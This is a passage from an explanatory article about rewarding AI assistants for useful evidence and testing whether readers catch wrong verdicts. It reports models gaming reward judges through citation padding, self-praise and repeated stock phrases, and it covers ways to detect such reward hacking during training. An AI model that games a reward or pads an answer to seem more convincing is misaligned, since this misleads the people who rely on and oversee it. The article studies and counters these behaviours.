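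Naboulsi's questions without real sources work in much the same way, since any citation is false. To check that no source existed, Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles, then used a language model to compare meanings and rejected any question that came too close to a real work. In a trial, the comparison caught all 30 known near-duplicates.

The log test is the simplest for a program to run. A mismatch between the log and the assistant's record proves that the record is false. A match is weaker evidence, because the log shows that the assistant opened a file, not whether it compared the totals. If an assistant opened all 40 invoices but missed a planted $360 error, the developer has reason to doubt that it compared the totals.

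### Penalties that can remove real findings

Developers can also build limits on padding directly into the reward. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* when they trained InternReviewer, a model that reviews scientific papers and searches for related work. It gains 1 point if the citations in its text match its reference list and loses 1 if they don't. It then loses points for:

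- listing the same reference twice (0.6 points)
- numbering references out of order (0.3 points)
- averaging more than 3.5 citations per source
- citing any paper that doesn't appear in its search log (1 point).

The reward also limits the number of different references, usually to between two and five. During training, InternReviewer's average score for citing only papers it had found rose from −0.82 to 0.86.

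The limit of 3.5 citations per source catches a review that cites one paper repeatedly, but it would miss much of the padding in the guidebook example, where 12 citations refer to nine sources, an average of 1.3 each. The other rules would catch the repeats and the invented sources, but none of the citation rules tests whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it.

The same limit would penalize some good evidence. Suppose a lease differs in eight places from the emails, which are all in one file. If the assistant cites both documents for each difference, it gives 16 citations to two sources, or eight per source. Every citation is necessary, but the average is more than twice the limit.

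A crude length penalty can do more damage. InternReviewer gains 0.5 points if its review has between 2,000 and 10,000 characters and loses 0.5 otherwise. Suppose a developer used this rule for an assistant that had found 40 real faults in a contract and needed 300 characters to describe each. The full list would have 12,000 characters. The assistant could score one point higher by dropping seven of the faults, which would shorten the list to 9,900 characters. Su and colleagues don't report whether their limits removed real findings.

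InternReviewer also gets its full reward for tool use only if it makes one or two focused searches. It scored the maximum of 1.00 on this measure, while GPT-5.2 scored −0.55, mainly because it searched too much. But people preferred GPT-5.2's reviews to human-written ones 90% of the time, compared with 85% for InternReviewer and 80% for the model before training. These rates are all multiples of 5%, so they probably come from a small number of comparisons, but they don't suggest that the extra searches made the reviews worse.

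Penalizing useless entries is safer than penalizing length. A developer who plants errors in the test material could give 1 point for each real fault the assistant reports and subtract 0.5 for each repeat, trivial remark or false finding. An assistant that reports 40 real faults would earn 40 points, and adding ten trivial remarks would reduce this to 35. Leaving out a real fault would never raise its score. If 40 findings are too many to read at once, the assistant can put the most serious ones first.

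ARBITER's length penalty and the 20-page cap in Citation-aware Rubric Rewards are less likely to remove real evidence, but neither tests whether an entry is useful.

### Finding new kinds of padding during training

A developer can't list every kind of padding in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In their method, Dynalize, the reward for an answer is

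reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The list of penalties starts out empty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can then add one penalty to the list. A smaller judge model checks every new answer against the list. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

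Baldo and colleagues tested Dynalize on counselling and creative writing. Without the penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all stories contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. With the penalties, the counselling score late in training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without them, and the writing score was 60.8, compared with 56.0.

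They also tried to repair the counselling reward model by training it on about 15,000 more comparisons that targeted the habits Dynalize had found. A model trained with the repaired version developed mostly different bad habits, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. This suggests that repairing a reward model once, before using it for training, won't be enough.

Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared, and checking every answer takes extra computing time. It could also cause a problem with evidence, a use that Baldo and colleagues did not test. Good findings repeat the same format by design. Each finding about a lease, for example, should give the clause, its wording and the email it contradicts. A language model looking for repeated patterns might penalize this format, so a person should read each new penalty before it takes effect.

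Another approach is to monitor training for signs of gaming. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a way to test methods for detecting gaming. They gave a judge a known bias by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also kept the score without this bonus, so they could see when a model began to collect the bonus without improving its answers. This happened in six of eight training runs.

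Self-praise is also a form of padding. The unhelpful reply about the invoices includes an example: "I double-checked these findings and am confident in them". Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using a judge that favoured self-praise. It scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without that bias.

Models learned to exploit a judge sooner when the feature it favoured already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise took about 460 to 480 training steps to emerge, while blessing phrases in medical answers took 68. Citations often appear in good answers, so a model may learn quite early to exploit a judge that favours them.

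The researchers built an agent that looked for gaming by comparing answers from early and late in training. Without access to the bonus, it detected the gaming in all six runs, and its best version estimated when the gaming began to within 20 training steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. A single padded answer can look reasonable, and the pattern becomes obvious only when thousands of answers share it.

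Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose while training was helping. With the weak judge, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three larger models' scores. The weak judge's own scores kept rising until about the end of the run, so a developer who relied on them would have kept training too long.

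Developers can use these detectors to decide when to stop training, but they still need to fix the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies which criteria the judge scores during training, which limits the influence of any one of them. The drawback is that a criterion that penalizes padding will sometimes be missing too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check and shows the judge only the material it needs. For citations, a program could look up the sources, find exact repeats and read the tool log. The judge would see one claim and one passage at a time, so it wouldn't know how many other citations the reply contained. If a claim needed two passages together, the judge would have to see both.

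## Testing whether people catch more errors with the evidence

Evidence that passes every test for padding may still make readers more confident in a verdict without making them better at noticing when it is wrong. To check for this, a developer has to show people a mix of right and wrong verdicts and see which ones they accept.

### Why many explanations don't help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In one of its examples, an AI system says that a maze has a path to the exit. A person given only that answer has to trust it or solve the maze, but if the system also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. As with ARBITER's counterexamples, this check works in only one direction, because a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one.

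The same kind of explanation can settle one question and be useless for another. A highlighted sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, if the reader trusts the source. But highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that the review is positive, and in Fok and Weld's example the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

Fok and Weld studied when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Even a poor assistant can help a little if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a system identifies only 10% of pictures correctly, but a person can always tell from its evidence whether it is right. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept the system's correct answers and work out the rest, and would then be right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80).

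They sorted 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Person and AI beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people who saw only the system's answer and its confidence also beat both, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but it comes from only five results, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification.

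*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also casts some doubt on one of the five studies, in which people questioned a chatbot. In a reanalysis of its data, people who asked the chatbot more than once were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Some of the benefit may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's, without verifying anything.

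### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An early experiment with ChatGPT shows how much an average can hide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to check. The researchers divided the workers into five groups, which saw different material. This is how often each group judged the claims correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's standard explanation reached the right answer:

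| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% unaided. They spent 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. When the explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people who had no help. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this and choose the explanation.

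People who saw both the explanation and the passages were still right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. They probably read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 16 people and ChatGPT was wrong on only about four of each person's claims.

When people who saw only the explanation caught a wrong answer, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, so a reader could see the mistake without another source.

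Arguments for both answers helped people when the standard explanation was wrong but hurt them when it was right, because ChatGPT could also write a convincing argument for a false answer. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and told them the chatbot was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers before questioning the chatbot helped people when it was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall.

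In that study, people who questioned the chatbot were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its first answer to every question. In a second study, people became more confident in a chatbot's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Links that few people open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately. Their preregistered experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. These are the shares of participants who gave the right answer:

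| What Theta returned | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and three links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation helped in both cases. When the answer was wrong, adding both an explanation and links raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.61 on a seven-point scale, but their accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points.

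Participants opened a link for only 22–28% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who opened a link also spent 2.1 minutes on each question instead of 1.1. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. Most people who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

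Links may also reassure people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Some people saw random citations, taken from other participants' questions. The researchers report that even these raised trust, though by only about 0.13 points in their model, compared with 0.39 for relevant citations.

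Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. They counted holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address as checking. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have made them doubt those answers, or they may have checked answers they already doubted. The study measured trust but not whether participants recognized wrong answers, so it can't show whether the citations led to better decisions.

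### Highlights that speed up the reader

In *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the important facts in a question and use matching colours where those facts appeared in the answer. They then asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw similar answers with the highlights removed.

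| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With the highlights, students took about a quarter less time but missed many more wrong answers. A matching colour shows where a fact came from, but not whether the model used it correctly. Students may have treated the matching colours as a sign that the whole answer was right.

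Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, since models are usually right. By their figures, highlights improve accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model got 900 of 1,000 answers right, students would judge about 815 answers correctly with highlights and 782 without them. But with highlights they would accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. Whether highlights are an improvement therefore depends on how much harm is done by accepting a wrong answer.

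### Evidence one click away

Opening a link takes effort, and the reader then has to find the relevant passage. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) cited the 22–28% click rate in *Show me the evidence* and made the evidence easier to reach by putting two short documents on the same page as the verdict, each behind a box that opened with one click.

The study's 208 crowdworkers judged verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. A fairly small Qwen model had labelled each claim true or false and given a certainty, such as 31%. Half of its verdicts were wrong. The crowdworkers had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

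Everyone could open the evidence, but the three groups saw different explanations:

- One group saw reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the documents.
- One group saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.
- One group saw only the verdict and certainty restated in a sentence.

For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model called this false, and the explanation quoted a document saying that a windmill at a good site could generate that much energy within three years. A reader could open the document and look for the quotation.

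Participants used the evidence far more than people in the experiments with links. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. After each decision, participants also listed what they had based it on:

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions based on evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
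| Decisions based on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

People in every group named the evidence more often than any other source, although its lead over the explanation wasn't statistically significant in the group that saw reasons for the certainty. People who saw an explanation opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanation had already quoted the relevant part. They were still about as likely as the others to say they had relied on the evidence.

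The explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong verdicts, unlike those in the studies by Si and Kim. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to specific evidence make mistakes easier to notice. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Still, the group that saw reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than the group that saw no explanation. The study could have missed a small effect, so it doesn't prove that such explanations are harmless.

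People also rated the explanations of the verdict as more useful than the restated verdict (5.12 versus 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but their decisions did not differ significantly. Sun (2026) distinguishes how convincing an explanation seems from whether it helps people reach their goal in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this experiment. A developer who asks readers only whether they found the evidence helpful could easily confuse the two.

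People who trusted the system less used the evidence more, as Ding and colleagues found with citations. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This suggests that people who trust an assistant too much, and so need the evidence most, may not read it.

Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people caught because of it. All participants judged the same eight claims, only four of which had wrong verdicts. They were crowdworkers who knew their task was to judge the system, and someone checking a lease after work may be less patient. Choosing "do more research" also had no downside for them and didn't require them to find the error. Even under these favourable conditions, participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts.

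The researchers had also left out the names of the sources so that people's opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. Participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some treated statistics as a sign of quality. An assistant should normally name its sources, since readers will otherwise judge them by less reliable clues.

### What each format let people test

These experiments used different tasks, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another. The results make more sense if we look at what readers could check and how much work it took:

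| Format | What readers could check | Work required | Effect on catching wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone (Si, Kim) | Whether it contradicted itself | About a minute | Worse than no explanation |
| Ten passages (Si) | The claim itself | 2.5 minutes | Slightly better than no help |
| Links (Kim) | The claim itself | Opening and searching a web page | Better, although few people clicked |
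| Highlights (Nguyen) | Where the facts came from | 47 seconds | Worse than no highlights |
| Quotations with documents (Warren) | The quotation and its context | One click and some reading | No clear change from documents alone |

Explanations and highlights made an answer quicker to accept without giving readers a good way to test it. Readers could test an answer using passages and links, but this took more effort than many people would make. Quoting the evidence and putting the document beside it seems the most promising compromise, because readers can check the quotation easily. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, but none of these experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

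### A test a developer could run

A developer can test this by showing people the same verdicts with and without evidence. Suppose the task is still to check leases against the emails that set their terms. The developer plants errors in some of the leases, runs the assistant on all of them, and saves the verdicts and evidence it produces. The verdicts people see should include both false alarms about good leases and passes for faulty ones.

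The developer then assigns readers at random to two groups. Everyone gets the leases and emails, but only one group gets the assistant's evidence along with its verdict. Each reader sees a lease only once and doesn't learn how many verdicts are wrong. For each group, the developer measures:

- the share of wrong verdicts that readers caught
- the share of right verdicts that readers rejected
- the minutes they spent on each verdict.

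Readers should also have to say where the problem is, so that a lucky rejection doesn't count as a catch. Asking how confident they are would show whether evidence makes them surer of wrong verdicts. Adding a third group that gets no verdict would show whether the assistant helps at all. The developer should calculate how well readers would do by accepting every verdict, since the readers in Recchia and colleagues' study did worse than that.

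The test needs enough wrong verdicts. If *p* and *q* are the shares that the two groups would catch, a common rule for the number of decisions needed per group is

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of wrong verdicts that readers accept, at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to judge about 353 wrong verdicts. If each reader sees four, each group needs about 90 readers, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

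### When evidence saves time but hides errors

Here are some invented results for 1,000 decisions in each group, with 800 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts caught | 140 (70%) | 110 (55%) |
| Right verdicts rejected | 160 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 830 |
| Minutes per verdict | 6 | 4 |

Readers who see the evidence miss 30 more wrong verdicts than readers who don't, even though they make 50 more correct decisions overall and take a third less time. Only the group with the evidence beats the 800 correct decisions that a reader would get by accepting every verdict.

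If rejecting a right verdict wastes 15 minutes, the evidence saves 1,200 minutes by preventing 80 such rejections. Adding the 2,000 minutes saved on reading gives 3,200, or about 107 minutes for each of the 30 extra misses. The evidence is therefore worth having if an unnoticed wrong verdict does less harm than losing about an hour and three quarters. A wrong notice period in a lease could easily do a tenant more harm than that.

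Before dropping the evidence, the developer should look at which wrong verdicts people missed:

| Wrong verdict | Caught with verdict only | Caught with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm about a good lease | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Pass for a faulty lease | 80 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The evidence works well for false alarms, because readers can open the clause and see that nothing is wrong. It works less well when the assistant reports no problem, perhaps because the assistant wrote "rent, deposit, notice and repairs all match" and readers accepted the list instead of comparing the terms themselves.

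The developer should keep the evidence for reported faults and change the evidence for passes. For each term, the assistant could quote the lease and the email side by side, so that "90 days" appears next to "60 days" even if the assistant overlooked the difference. It should start with a list of anything it didn't check. If people still miss too many errors, the developer could ask them to decide for themselves before seeing the verdict. Fok and Weld note that methods like this can improve accuracy but take more time and effort.

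The developer then has to repeat the test with new readers and new leases. If people now catch 75 of the 100 wrong passes and still catch 85 of the false alarms, they catch 160 wrong verdicts, 20 more than with the verdict alone. If the new format takes five minutes to read instead of four, people still spend a minute less on each verdict than they did without the evidence.

The developer can also use the results to guide training, but should choose the reward carefully. GopherCite's raters judged whether a quotation convinced them, and a model can raise that kind of score by making wrong answers more convincing. It would be safer to reward the model when readers accept its right verdicts or reject its wrong ones. Evidence that helps a reader catch the model's mistake would then be rewarded, much as DeepSeek rewarded its proof writer for pointing out flaws in its own proofs.
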